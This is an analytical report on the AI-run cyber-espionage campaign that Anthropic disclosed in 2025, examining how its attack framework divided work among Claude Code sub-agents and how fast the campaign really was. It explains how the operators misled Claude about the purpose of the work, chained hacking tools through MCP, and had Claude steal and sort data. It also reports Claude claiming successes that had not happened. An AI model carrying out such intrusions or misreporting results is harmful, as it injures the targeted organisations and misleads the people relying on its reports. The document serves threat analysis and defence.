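# The speed of the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

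## What Anthropic reported

In September 2025 a group of hackers used Claude Code, an AI programming tool made by Anthropic, to try to break into the computer systems of about thirty companies and government agencies in several countries. A few attempts succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but the AI did most of the technical work, at a pace that Anthropic called impossible for human hackers to match.

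Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November 2025 in a blog post, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a 13-page report of the same title. It believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention. It calls the group behind the attack GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors who misuse AI, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

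### From detection to the House hearing

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, within two weeks of the first attack it could later confirm. One of its automated detection systems flagged it, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days they worked out how far the operation reached, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. This work took them to late September, about seven weeks before the public heard of the campaign.

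The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) appeared the day Anthropic published its findings and included an interview with Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team. A day later, Anthropic corrected its blog post, which had greatly overstated the rate of requests. On 26 November, three Republican chairmen in the US House of Representatives asked the company to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

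Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath at the hearing on 17 December and submitted a written statement. Both are in the printed transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The written statement includes several facts that are not in Anthropic's November report.

Nearly all the first-hand information comes from Anthropic's two documents, Klein's interviews and Graham's testimony. The company saw what the operators did with Claude but had no comparable view of their other tools. It did not name any of the targets. It also did not explain in its report how it had identified the hackers, as the New York Times pointed out in a story that The Star reprinted as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), though Klein gave some of the grounds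 in an interview that month. Members of Congress and most journalists relied on the same material, so their agreement with Anthropic's account adds little evidence for it.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic wrote that the operation "targeted roughly 30 entities" and that its investigators had validated "a handful of successful intrusions". The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that most of the attempts failed.

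Neither of Anthropic's documents gives an exact number for the handful of successful intrusions. The only published count is in The Wall Street Journal, which reported that "as many as four" succeeded before Anthropic blocked the accounts, and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. That count implies a success rate of at most about 13 percent.

The larger number is slightly unclear too, because Graham's written statement refers to "roughly 30 entities" in one place and approximately thirty "systems" in another. A single company can own thousands of systems, so the two are not interchangeable. Anthropic's own report gives the figure in entities, which is the safer reading.

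Some coverage described all the targets as if they had been breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the more careful articles on the case, opens by saying that the group used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations". MITRE, an American nonprofit that keeps a catalogue of attack techniques, makes a subtler version of the same mistake. Its entry on the campaign lists every activity, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, as taking place "at approximately 30 entities", which a reader could easily take to mean that thirty organisations lost data.

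Graham said at the hearing that nobody had broken into Anthropic and that the hackers had misused its product through their own accounts. This corrected the House Committee on Homeland Security's November announcement, which had described the operation as an attack "against the U.S. company", meaning Anthropic. At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", which the published facts do not establish. Graham's statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among those breached, but would not say whether any part of it had been a target.

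### The tools and the stages of an intrusion

Claude is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. When it is used as a chatbot, a person has to act on its advice. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses again. The loop can run for hours without anyone typing.

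Claude Code is an agent of this kind, built for programmers. It works in the terminal, the window where programmers type commands, and can read a project's files, write code and run it. It can also use other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a document store. GTG-1002 connected Claude to a web browser and to security-testing programs such as network scanners and password crackers, most of them freely available and used daily by legitimate testers. The operators also wrote their own software, the attack framework, to assign tasks to many Claude sessions and collect the results.

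Klein told CyberScoop that misuse had progressed quickly. In March 2025, malicious users were still copying text back and forth between a chatbot and their own machines. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. He called the September operation "the most autonomous misuse we've seen" but said the phrase was relative, because people had put a great deal of work into building the framework.

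Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages. MITRE's standard matrix has fourteen columns, but five activities are enough to follow this case. Reconnaissance means finding out which computers and services a target runs and which look weak. Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access. The intruder then collects credentials, such as passwords and the digital certificates that machines accept as proof of identity. These credentials allow lateral movement from the first compromised system to others in the same network. The last stage is data theft, or exfiltration, in which the intruder copies out whatever seems valuable.

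Anthropic reported that Claude took part in all five. In the attack on one technology company, it queried databases, extracted the contents, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. It kept written records throughout, which let one operator take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

Most of the attempts failed, so the stages that follow a break-in, such as credential theft, lateral movement and exfiltration, can have happened at only a handful of organisations. Anything Anthropic reported about the pace of these stages therefore rests on perhaps four cases, while its observations of reconnaissance could draw on many more.

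### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic presented the campaign as an escalation from a case it had published three months earlier in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). In that case, a single criminal, labelled GTG-2002, used Claude Code to steal data and extort money from its owners. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic called the method "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it.

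Anthropic wrote in November that humans in that case were "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The criminal worked alongside Claude during live intrusions and asked for help as problems came up. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, named a target, started the framework and returned at a few decision points.

The two campaigns differed, but less sharply than the November account suggests. The August report already credited Claude Code with "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take and how to word the ransom demands, and called it an active operator as well as a consultant. By September, people stepped in less often, and the operators had handed more of the sequencing between tasks to software. The number of victims did not obviously go up. The lone extortionist may have affected 17 organisations or more, while the state-sponsored group, GTG-1002,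 got into four at most. The extortionist took whatever looked vulnerable, whereas GTG-1002 went after selected and presumably better-defended targets, so the two figures are a poor measure of which method works better, though they do show that greater autonomy does not necessarily bring greater success.

### Who was behind it

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this assessment rested mainly on technical evidence from the network the operators used to disguise their connections, targets that fitted known Chinese interests, and activity that followed the Chinese working day, with pauses for lunch and national holidays. Klein had given CyberScoop similar grounds in November and said there was other evidence he could not disclose. In its 2026 review, Anthropic used the milder phrase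 "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

The day after publication, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian about the accusation. Lin said that he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it under its laws, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025).

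### Three meanings of speed

Speed drew the most attention in this case, but people used the word loosely. In his opening remarks to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham went straight from the estimate that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work to "a significant increase in the speed and scale of operations". Automating most of the work does not establish such an increase. A dishwasher, for example, does nearly all of the washing but takes longer than a person washing by hand. It helps to distinguish three quantities when judging how fast GTG-1002 was.

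Anthropic described "physically impossible request rates", where a request is a single action, such as a call to a tool or a message to a target's computer. In its corrected blog post, it reported thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Such a rate is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. It is weaker evidence of progress, since ordinary scanning software has long sent requests faster than any person could, and a thousand requests may turn up nothing.

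Elapsed time is the time from the start of a stage to its end, including any wait for a person to read the results and approve the next step. Defenders care about this measure most because it limits how long they have to notice an intruder before data is stolen. An operation can send requests at a very high rate and still be slow by this measure if it waits overnight for a person's approval. Anthropic wrote that Claude performed reconnaissance "in a fraction of the time" a human team would have needed, but did not specify the fraction in its blog post.

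GTG-1002's framework also ran reconnaissance against several organisations in parallel and kept a separate working record for each. If reconnaissance of one organisation took a day, for example, thirty organisations would take a month one after another but only a day in parallel. The attacker would finish much sooner, but each target would still have a day in which to notice. When Anthropic set out in 2026 how it judges what AI adds to an attack, it listed speed, scale and depth as separate questions, and this gain would fall under scale.

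## How the attack framework divided the work

Someone who breaks into a network by hand spends much of the time reading the output of the last command, deciding what to try next, looking up what a colleague found yesterday, or waiting for that colleague to come back. GTG-1002's attack framework removed many of these delays. Anthropic has not published timings with and without any particular feature, so the link between each feature and the campaign's speed is an inference from the framework's design.

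### One target from start to finish

An operator began by entering a target, which could be an organisation or its network, according to Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers ran attacks "literally with the click of a button, and then with minimal human interaction". They had misled Claude about the purpose of the work.

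After the click, the framework split the job into small technical tasks. Anthropic's examples are scanning for weaknesses, checking credentials, extracting data and lateral movement. Each task went to a Claude session working as a "sub-agent", an agent that handles one part of a larger job. The framework stored each session's results and used them to set the next task. If reconnaissance turned up a promising server, for instance, the next task might be to examine it more closely. At a few points the framework paused for a person's approval.

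This arrangement removed the wait between commands in a session, because nobody had to read each result before the next command could run. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude had carried out dozens of tool operations this way, deciding what to probe next without waiting for the operator. The arrangement also removed the wait between sessions, since nobody had to assign the next job.

Conventional scripts can also run for hours without a person, but they follow fixed steps. When a script encounters a system its author did not foresee, it tends to stop or produce useless output, and a person has to work out why. Claude could read an unexpected result and try something else. Anthropic reported that Claude did this when it encountered unfamiliar systems inside a victim's cloud environment. This ability to adapt is probably the largest difference between the framework and older automation,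 though the only evidence for it is Anthropic's description.

It is less clear how much of the planning Claude did. Anthropic describes Claude in one paragraph as the "orchestration system" that broke attacks into tasks, and in the next as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose own logic tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to another. Both descriptions can be true if some Claude sessions planned while others carried out the plans, and Anthropic's summary mentions sessions working in groups as "orchestrators and agents". The division affects speed because ordinary code can pass on a task almost instantly and in the same way every time, whereas a language model takes longer and can plan badly. CyberScoop quoted Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on this gap in what is known: "We don't know how the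 agent chains operated".

### Many targets at once

The framework worked on several targets in parallel, whereas a small team working by hand has to finish with one organisation, or put it aside, before giving another its full attention. Work on one target could also continue while work on another was paused for an operator's decision.

Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers had created a network of many accounts, which used separate instances of the model for parts of the attacks on different targets. An instance is one running copy of the model. It works from the text it is given and does not automatically have access to the other copies' work. Keeping a separate record for each target therefore made it less likely that details of one company's network would end up in the work on another's.

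Graham mentioned the accounts only to explain how the group avoided detection, but they may also have made the campaign faster. Commercial AI services usually limit how much one account can use, so more accounts would normally allow more simultaneous sessions and a higher combined request rate. Neither Graham nor Anthropic's November report gives the number of accounts or sessions. The figure of roughly thirty targets covers the whole campaign, and nobody has published how many the group was working on at once.

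Anthropic had used the same division of work among agents in an ordinary product, a research assistant that searches for information. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes how a lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. The system can handle complex questions faster and more thoroughly than a single agent.

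Running many sessions at once speeds up an intrusion less evenly than a literature search. Reconnaissance consists largely of independent checks, which many sessions can divide among themselves. According to Anthropic, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (the points at which a system accepts connections) across the targets' systems. Later steps depend on one another. An intruder cannot test a stolen password before finding it, or copy a database before reaching the machine that holds it. Extra sessions let an intruder work on more targets at once, but they do little to speed up dependent steps inside one network.

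### Records that let the work resume

A language model does not remember earlier sessions unless someone gives it a record of them. In an operation lasting several days, this would soon cause delays, because an operator would have to explain again each morning which systems Claude had examined, what it had found and what remained to be done.

GTG-1002's framework kept operational context outside the model. Anthropic wrote that Claude retained this context across sessions spanning several days, so operators could resume a complex campaign without reconstructing its progress by hand. The group kept office hours and took holidays, so this avoided a delay after every break.

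Claude kept records in structured text files that listed the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, the methods it had used and how far the attack had progressed. Human hackers keep notes too, but they have to stop working to write them, and their notes are often hard for anyone else to use. With Claude's files, a second operator could take over work on a target without a long briefing from the first. Operators also used the files to decide what to do next.

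According to Anthropic's blog post, the files would also help the framework plan the next stage of the group's operations. So both people and the framework would use them, which explains why the group would want them in a consistent format.

Errors in the stored records could slow the campaign. Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, such as obtaining credentials that turned out not to work. Later sessions could build on a recorded false result until a person or a failed test exposed it. Redoing the affected work could then use up the time that the framework saved by not reconstructing past work.

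### Sorting the stolen data

Spies usually steal more than they can quickly read. Someone has to find the valuable documents among routine logs, duplicates and files that only the targeted company's staff would understand, and this can take far longer than copying the data.

Claude did much of this sorting during the operation and gave the operator a summary. Anthropic later reported that Claude had gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, along with documents describing how the victim's systems were built. A person who spent one minute on each of 20,000 records would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Claude may have saved less time than that, because Anthropic does not say that it read every record, and an ordinary search program could have narrowed them down first.

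The timing of a summary may matter more than the hours of labour it saves. If analysts take weeks to discover that one database is worth having, the intruder may have lost access by then, but a summary that arrives while the intruder still has access can guide the next theft. In the case that Anthropic described in 2026, a human operator still controlled the last step, directing the final download to the attackers' own machine.

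As indirect evidence of this analysis, Anthropic reported that Claude took in far more data than it put out. Anthropic took this as confirmation that Claude was examining stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. The imbalance fits that interpretation, but network scanners and other tools also produce long output that a model has to read before choosing a short command, so the imbalance alone doesn't establish how much of the input was stolen data.

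### Ordinary tools, custom connections

GTG-1002 used free network scanners and password crackers, along with standard tools for attacking databases and analysing other programs. The group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system made for security testing, according to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. Using existing tools saved the group the time needed to develop its own.

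The custom part was the software that connected Claude to these tools. The group set up several MCP servers, which are programs that pass a model's request to a tool and return the result in a form the model can read. Different servers let Claude run commands on dedicated testing machines, control a web browser, analyse code, carry out systematic tests and check whether a test had worked. Anthropic wrote that the development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". The servers removed the need to copy text back and forth between a chat window and the tools.

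The framework did not make the tools themselves faster. A scan that takes an hour when a person starts it also takes an hour when Claude does. But the framework could shorten the gaps before and after the scan, or run several scans at once. A stage therefore sped up more if more of it had consisted of reading, deciding and waiting for people.

Anthropic has consistently said that the attack methods were not new. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign applied existing methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new techniques. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which draws on Anthropic's account, lists the steps under general headings such as vulnerability scanning, account discovery and automated collection.

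Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques for GTG-1002, spread over 13 of the 14 broad categories in MITRE's catalogue. The median account in their study used 16, and several that they rated low-risk used more than 30. Yet they gave GTG-1002 a risk score of 100 out of 100 and called it the highest-risk actor they had observed. They attributed the difference to the "scaffolding" around the model, the code and tools that let Claude link one stage of an attack to the next.

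The score of 100 adds little independent support, because Anthropic designed the scale and includes the model's contribution to the harm in the score. The technique count is more useful because it shows that GTG-1002's range of methods was unremarkable among the people Anthropic had banned. But the count could not capture what Anthropic considers new, since MITRE's catalogue had no category for an AI agent that runs a whole sequence of steps. An attack can use no new techniques and still be run in a new way, and how it was run matters more for the question of speed.

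### The work before the first click

People built the framework, and Klein told CyberScoop that this work was "human intensive" and "the hardest part of this entire system". The software had to handle scripts, set up servers and make sure that every step ran correctly. Connecting the tools through MCP took coding skill and planning. CyberScoop also concluded that people had to keep checking that these systems worked during the campaign.

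Klein discussed the attack framework in April 2026 at a cybersecurity summit run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. "Once it was built, it was fairly easy", he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026). He described the human as a supervisor.

Anthropic's account of the pace of the attacks therefore does not include the time the group spent preparing. The company has not said how long the framework took to build or how many people worked on it, and it may not know, since it could see only what the group did with Claude. The MCP standard appeared some nine or ten months before the first confirmed attack, so the group can have spent no longer than that on the parts of the framework that relied on it, and could have spent only a few weeks.

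The order of events is slightly uncertain too. Anthropic's blog post says that the operators chose their targets and then developed the framework, but Klein described a framework that already existed when an operator entered a target. The group may have picked its first targets, built the framework and added other targets later. For those first targets, timing the attack from when the group chose them, rather than from the click, would include the time spent building the framework.

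Whether to count the preparation time depends on the purpose of the measurement. The months an attacker spent writing software beforehand don't help a defender whose network is already under attack. A comparison with the total effort of a conventional hacking team should include those months, though the preparation time per target falls as the group reuses the framework. For example, if the framework took sixty days to build and the group used it against thirty targets, the preparation would come to two days per target.

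A group starting now would have less to build. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that this way of working has spread to other attackers, and that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the same scaffolding. Claude Code can now delegate work to as many as a thousand copies in a single run, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

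## The request rate and its correction

The best-known figure for the framework's pace is the number of requests Claude made per second at the peak of the campaign. Anthropic first published a figure that was hundreds of times too high, then corrected it a day later.

### From thousands per second to several

In its blog post of 13 November 2025, Anthropic put the speed at "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November it changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a note at the foot of the post, giving both wordings and explaining that it had corrected an error.

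"Thousands per second" means at least 2,000. If "multiple" means two to nine, the original rate was at least 220 times the corrected one, and quite possibly more than 1,000 times.

The note does not explain how the mistake happened. In the full report, Anthropic wrote that peak activity "included thousands of requests", which represented sustained rates of "multiple operations per second". Someone shortening that sentence for a general audience could easily have attached "per second" to the thousands of requests.

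Anthropic's corrected post still describes a speed that human hackers would have found "simply impossible to match", and the summary of the full report refers to "physically impossible request rates". Both phrases are defensible if they mean that one person cannot type and send several commands every second. But a reader who sees "physically impossible" without a number will probably imagine a rate closer to the original figure than to the corrected one.

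### The old figure in later coverage

The wrong figure kept appearing after the correction, and some writers made it stronger. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote that Claude "could make thousands of requests per second", which presents a rate supposedly observed in one campaign as a general ability of the model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* refers to the hackers "executing thousands of actions per second". The article places Anthropic's announcement in the previous week, so it was written after the correction. "Actions" is also a bigger claim than "requests", because it suggests completed steps of an attack. Technology Magazine (2026) still printed "thousands of requests per second" in its January issue.

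The Cyber Express' *Chinese Hackers Weaponize Claude AI to Execute First Autonomous Cyber Espionage* (2025) opens with a rate of thousands of requests per second, then near the end repeats the full report's "multiple operations per second" without commenting on the difference. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, keeps a copy of the article, so people who look up the case there can find the wrong rate in the first line.

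Officials mostly left out the request rate. In its letter inviting Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote of "a speed and scale unattainable for human operators" but gave no rate. Graham's written statement to the committee didn't give one either. Leaving out the rate avoided the error but gave members of Congress no way to judge what "unattainable" meant. Just Security, a website on law and national security, quoted the lower rate accurately and still called the pace impossible for human operators.

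In September 2026, Anthropic used a more informative unit, describing a criminal group's speed in hours between one step of an intrusion and another.

### What counts as a request

Anthropic does not define "request" in its report, and it switches from "requests" to "operations" within one sentence. It could have been counting calls to the model, in which Claude Code sends Claude the text of a session and gets back the next step. It could have been counting tool calls, in which Claude has a program run or a file opened. Or it could have been counting the messages those programs sent to the targets' computers.

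Anthropic's technical documentation does not settle what counts as a request. In *Rate limits*, a page for software developers, a request is a call to the model, and each customer organisation has a limit on how many it can make per minute. In its guide to monitoring Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes calls to the model from tool executions, but uses "a full request" for the whole chain of activity that one prompt sets off.

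These meanings can produce very different counts. Suppose an operator types one instruction, and Claude Code calls the model 20 times to carry it out. The model uses 25 tools along the way, one of which is a scanner that sends 10,000 messages to a target. Those same few minutes of work could be counted as one request, 20, 25, or more than 10,000.

"Requests" more likely means model calls or tool calls than messages sent to the targets, because Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude. A scanner running on the group's own machine sends its messages straight to the target, and Anthropic sees at most the results that the framework passes back to Claude. Anthropic could therefore count model calls and tool calls directly, but would have had to estimate the traffic to targets.

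If the figure refers to calls to the model, it describes a lot of work, since several times a second some copy of Claude was reading its material and producing a next step. If it refers to tool calls, it is harder to interpret, because one call might start a long scan and another might open a short text file. If it refers to messages sent to targets, it is unremarkable. Three messages per second, spread evenly over thirty organisations, would give each one a message every ten seconds, which a defender could easily miss in the normal traffic of a busy website.

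### How long the peak could have lasted

Anthropic has not published the exact number or rate of requests, or how long the peak lasted. The arithmetic below uses only assumed inputs to show which values would fit Anthropic's wording.

At three requests per second, 3,000 requests take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 9,000 and "multiple" means between two and nine, the peak could have lasted from just under four minutes to 75 minutes. Anthropic called the rates "sustained" in the full report, but the corrected blog post said there were "often" multiple requests per second, which implies that there were sometimes fewer. If so, the average rate was lower and the peak somewhat longer. Either way, the published figures could describe a single burst in a campaign that lasted days or weeks, so they do not establish its usual pace.

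A short burst of requests can still contain a lot of work. Someone who took one minute to read each result and type the next command would need 50 hours to issue 3,000 commands. But this comparison is fair only if each request replaced a command that a person would have typed, and many probably did not. For example, a competent hacker who had to open 3,000 files would write a short script to do it.

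### How many sessions the rate requires

A high combined rate does not require any one session to be fast. The relevant formula is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues:

requests in progress = requests started per second × seconds each request takes

The law applies to averages over a period in which requests finish at about the same rate as new ones start. It also applies to customers in a café. If two enter every minute and each stays for fifteen minutes, the café will contain thirty customers on average.

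If Claude made three requests per second and each took ten seconds, thirty requests would be in progress at any moment. Thirty ordinary sessions running side by side, each making one request every ten seconds, would produce that rate.

| Assumed rate | Time to make 3,000 requests | Requests in progress, at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per second | 25 minutes | 20 |
| 3 per second | about 17 minutes | 30 |
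| 9 per second | about 6 minutes | 90 |
| 1,000 per second | 3 seconds | 10,000 |

The number of sessions could be higher than the number of requests in progress, because a session may sit idle between requests. If each request were a ten-second call to the model, followed by ten seconds of waiting for a tool to finish, a rate of three requests per second would need sixty sessions. Sixty is still a modest number for software that runs many sessions in parallel.

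The original figure was hard to believe because even 1,000 requests per second, which is less than "thousands", would have kept 10,000 requests in progress at once (last row of the table). Account limits also make it hard to believe. Anthropic's documentation gives an example limit of 60 requests per minute, which it says might be enforced as one request per second. Under that limit, a group would need the accounts of three customer organisations to make three requests per second, and of a thousand to make 1,000. Nobody has published the limits that applied to GTG-1002, but Graham's "network of many accounts" could plausibly have produced the corrected rate.

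The same law clarifies the phrase "impossible for human hackers". If a person needs thirty seconds to read a result and type the next command, ninety people working at once would issue three commands per second. The rate was therefore out of reach for one person or a small team, but not for a large enough group. A government could in principle employ ninety hackers on one campaign, but it would have to pay and coordinate them, which GTG-1002 apparently did not need to do.

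### How ordinary scanners compare

Software without AI can send messages far faster than this. ZMap, a free program that researchers use to survey the internet, checks whether computers respond on a given port, a numbered channel for one kind of service. *Zippier ZMap* (Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) described improvements that let the program send almost 15 million probes per second. At that speed, and with a fast enough connection, it could take four and a half minutes to check one port at every public address in IPv4, the internet's older and still widely used addressing system.

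Another free scanner, masscan, sends 100 packets (small units of network data) per second by default. According to Debian's manual page for masscan, it can reach 25 million per second with a special driver and about 2.5 million without one on recent versions of Linux. Its default speed is about 33 times a rate of three per second, and ZMap's top speed is about five million times that rate. Even Anthropic's uncorrected figure would have been far below either program's top speed.

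Such tools are also common. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) attributes more than a third of all internet scanning traffic to ZMap and notes that attackers use it too. GTG-1002 also used scanners. If some of the reported requests were messages to targets, a person could have produced the same rate by starting a scan by hand and leaving it to run.

The comparison has limits, because a probe does far less work than a call to a language model. A probe is a tiny message sent to check whether anything responds. In one call, Claude might read several pages of output and write a piece of code, so three calls per second could advance an intrusion more than millions of probes would. Still, scanners exceed human speed without AI, so a rate beyond human ability is not a sign of AI.

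### Whether the tempo proves autonomy

Anthropic wrote that the request rate "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". "Interactive assistance" presumably means that a person asks Claude for help, reads the answer and then acts on it.

If the requests were calls to the model or to tools, a small team could not have approved every step as it happened, because nobody can read three answers per second, let alone act on them.

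Claude Code can make many requests after one instruction, so an operator can direct it closely and still generate a high request rate. The rate alone is therefore not enough to determine who made the decisions. If thirty open sessions each got a new instruction every ten minutes, the operators would have to write three instructions per minute, which is busy but feasible work for two or three people. If each instruction led to sixty requests, the sessions together would make three requests per second. People would be directing every session throughout, much as the lone extortionist did.

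A fixed script could also produce this rate with very little autonomy on Claude's part. Suppose the group had stolen 3,000 documents and written a simple program that sent them to Claude one at a time, asking how valuable each was. At three per second, the job would take about 17 minutes and match Anthropic's description of the peak, but Claude would decide nothing about how the intrusion proceeded. Anthropic has not said which stage of the campaign the peak came from, but Claude did sort large amounts of stolen data, so this explanation is plausible.

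Only the content of the sessions can show who made the decisions. An investigator would check whether each step depended on the result of the last one, and whether Claude or the framework's fixed code chose it. Anthropic could read much of this content. It credited the AI with most of the tactical work, citing "activity patterns" as well as tempo and the volume of requests, and it described cases in which Claude adapted to what it found. Its conclusion may therefore be right, but it rests mainly on Anthropic's reading of sessions whose logs the company has not published, and the request rate adds little support.

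The number of requests per human instruction would have been more informative than the number per second. Two campaigns could run at the same rate, but people would be far more involved in one with five requests per instruction than in one with 500. Anthropic may have found human instructions hard to count, because the framework also wrote instructions to Claude, and these can look much like ones that a person typed.

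### Why Claude read more than it wrote

Anthropic cited the imbalance between Claude's large input and small output as further confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen data. The way agents generally work, as well as long output from tools, could account for much of this imbalance.

Suppose a session runs for fifty steps, and at each step Claude writes a 50-word command and gets back 1,000 words of results. The new material comes to 50,000 words in and 2,500 words out, a ratio of 20 to 1. But the software normally resends the earlier part of the session with each call. If Anthropic counted the repeated text, the input would come to about 1.3 million words and the ratio would exceed 500 to 1 for the same work. Anthropic has published neither the ratio nor its method of counting.

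A programmer who asks Claude Code to find a bug will see a similar imbalance, because Claude may read dozens of files before changing two lines. In a chatbot conversation, a short question often gets a long explanation. The imbalance is therefore reasonable evidence that the group used Claude as an agent rather than mainly as an adviser, but weak evidence that the material Claude read was stolen.

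Claude could have written text for people to read even if its output was small. If Claude reads thousands of stolen records and writes a one-page summary for an operator, it is both analysing data and explaining it to a person, and the input is still much larger than the output.

The two arguments also overlap more than they seem to. A simple program that sends Claude 3,000 stolen documents would make several requests per second, and Claude would read each document in full and reply with a few words. An agent that planned and carried out an intrusion by itself could produce the same totals.

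## How long each stage took, and where people slowed it

Anthropic's full report includes two examples timed in hours and minutes, one of finding and exploiting a weakness and the other of extracting a database. These are the only stage timings in Anthropic's account of the campaign, but they give a better idea of how long an intrusion took than the request rate does.

### The two timed examples

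In the first example, Claude scanned the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. It then wrote a report for the operator, who read it and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and started to explore the systems inside. Anthropic reported that Claude's part took 1 to 4 hours and the operator's took 2 to 10 minutes.

The second example starts later, when the group already had stolen credentials. Claude logged in to a database, worked out how it was organised, copied user accounts and picked out the ones with the most privileges. It also created an extra account so the group could get back in. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by value and wrote a summary. The operator reviewed the summary before approving the final selection of data. Claude's part took 2 to 6 hours and the operator's took 5 to 20 minutes.

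The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals* (2025), which draws on an interview with Klein, reports that the hackers left Claude alone for hours and then spent as little as a couple of minutes on a review. That review time matches the low end of the first example, but both figures come from the same company, so this is not an independent measurement.

Anthropic did not say how many intrusions the figures come from. Each range could cover several cases or reflect uncertainty about a single one. Both examples end in success, so they can only describe the handful of organisations the group got into.

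Most attempts failed, and a estimate of how much work each successful break-in took should include the time spent on those failures. Suppose Claude spent 1 to 4 hours on each of thirty targets and got into four. That would be 30 to 120 hours in total, or 7.5 to 30 hours per success. The true figure could be lower if Claude gave up quickly on well-defended targets, or higher if it kept trying.

Anthropic did not explain how it measured the hours either. Claude sessions can run at the same time, so four simultaneous sessions that each worked for an hour could count as one hour of elapsed time or four hours of work. The operators' minutes are even harder to measure, because Anthropic could see when Claude delivered a report and when the next instruction arrived, but not what the operator did in between. The ranges may therefore be rough estimates. The calculations below treat them as elapsed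 time.

### The missing human baseline

In its blog post, Anthropic wrote that the AI's work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time". It gave no number and did not report timing a human team on the same or similar targets. Without that baseline, nobody can calculate from the 1 to 4 hours how many times faster Claude was. A skilled tester might need an afternoon to find and exploit one weakness and two weeks for another.

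VentureBeat reported that campaigns that once took three to six months now took 24 to 48 hours. It gave no source for the comparison, and neither figure appears in Anthropic's report. VentureBeat also attributed to the report a statement that traditional campaigns needed "10-15 skilled operators", but the report contains no such statement. The closest published support is Klein's remark to VentureBeat that "what took months now takes days", which may well be his honest impression but isn't a measurement.

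### Where Claude had to stop

Anthropic named three points at which the operation stopped until a person approved the next step. The first came before Claude moved from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the second before it used stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the third when the operators made final decisions about which data to take and keep.

In its blog post, Anthropic estimated a slightly higher number, "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", without listing them. The extra decisions could include choosing the target and reviewing the results of reconnaissance. CyberScoop found at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack.

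"Per hacking campaign" is also ambiguous. It more likely refers to the work on one target than to the whole operation, because Anthropic's full report describes operators starting "campaigns" by entering a target, and because six decisions would be very few for thirty organisations. On that reading, thirty targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions if all had gone through every stage. The real number must have been lower, since most attempts failed before the last stage.

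The sources differ somewhat on when Claude stopped for human review. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent the operator a list of the systems it had found and waited for a person to review it before testing them. Graham likewise told the House Committee on Homeland Security that operators reviewed the reconnaissance results and decided what to do next. But in the first timed example, Claude goes from scanning to tested attack code without a break, and the only review comes after that. Either the group did not always check the list, or the 2 to 10 minutes leave out one of the reviews.

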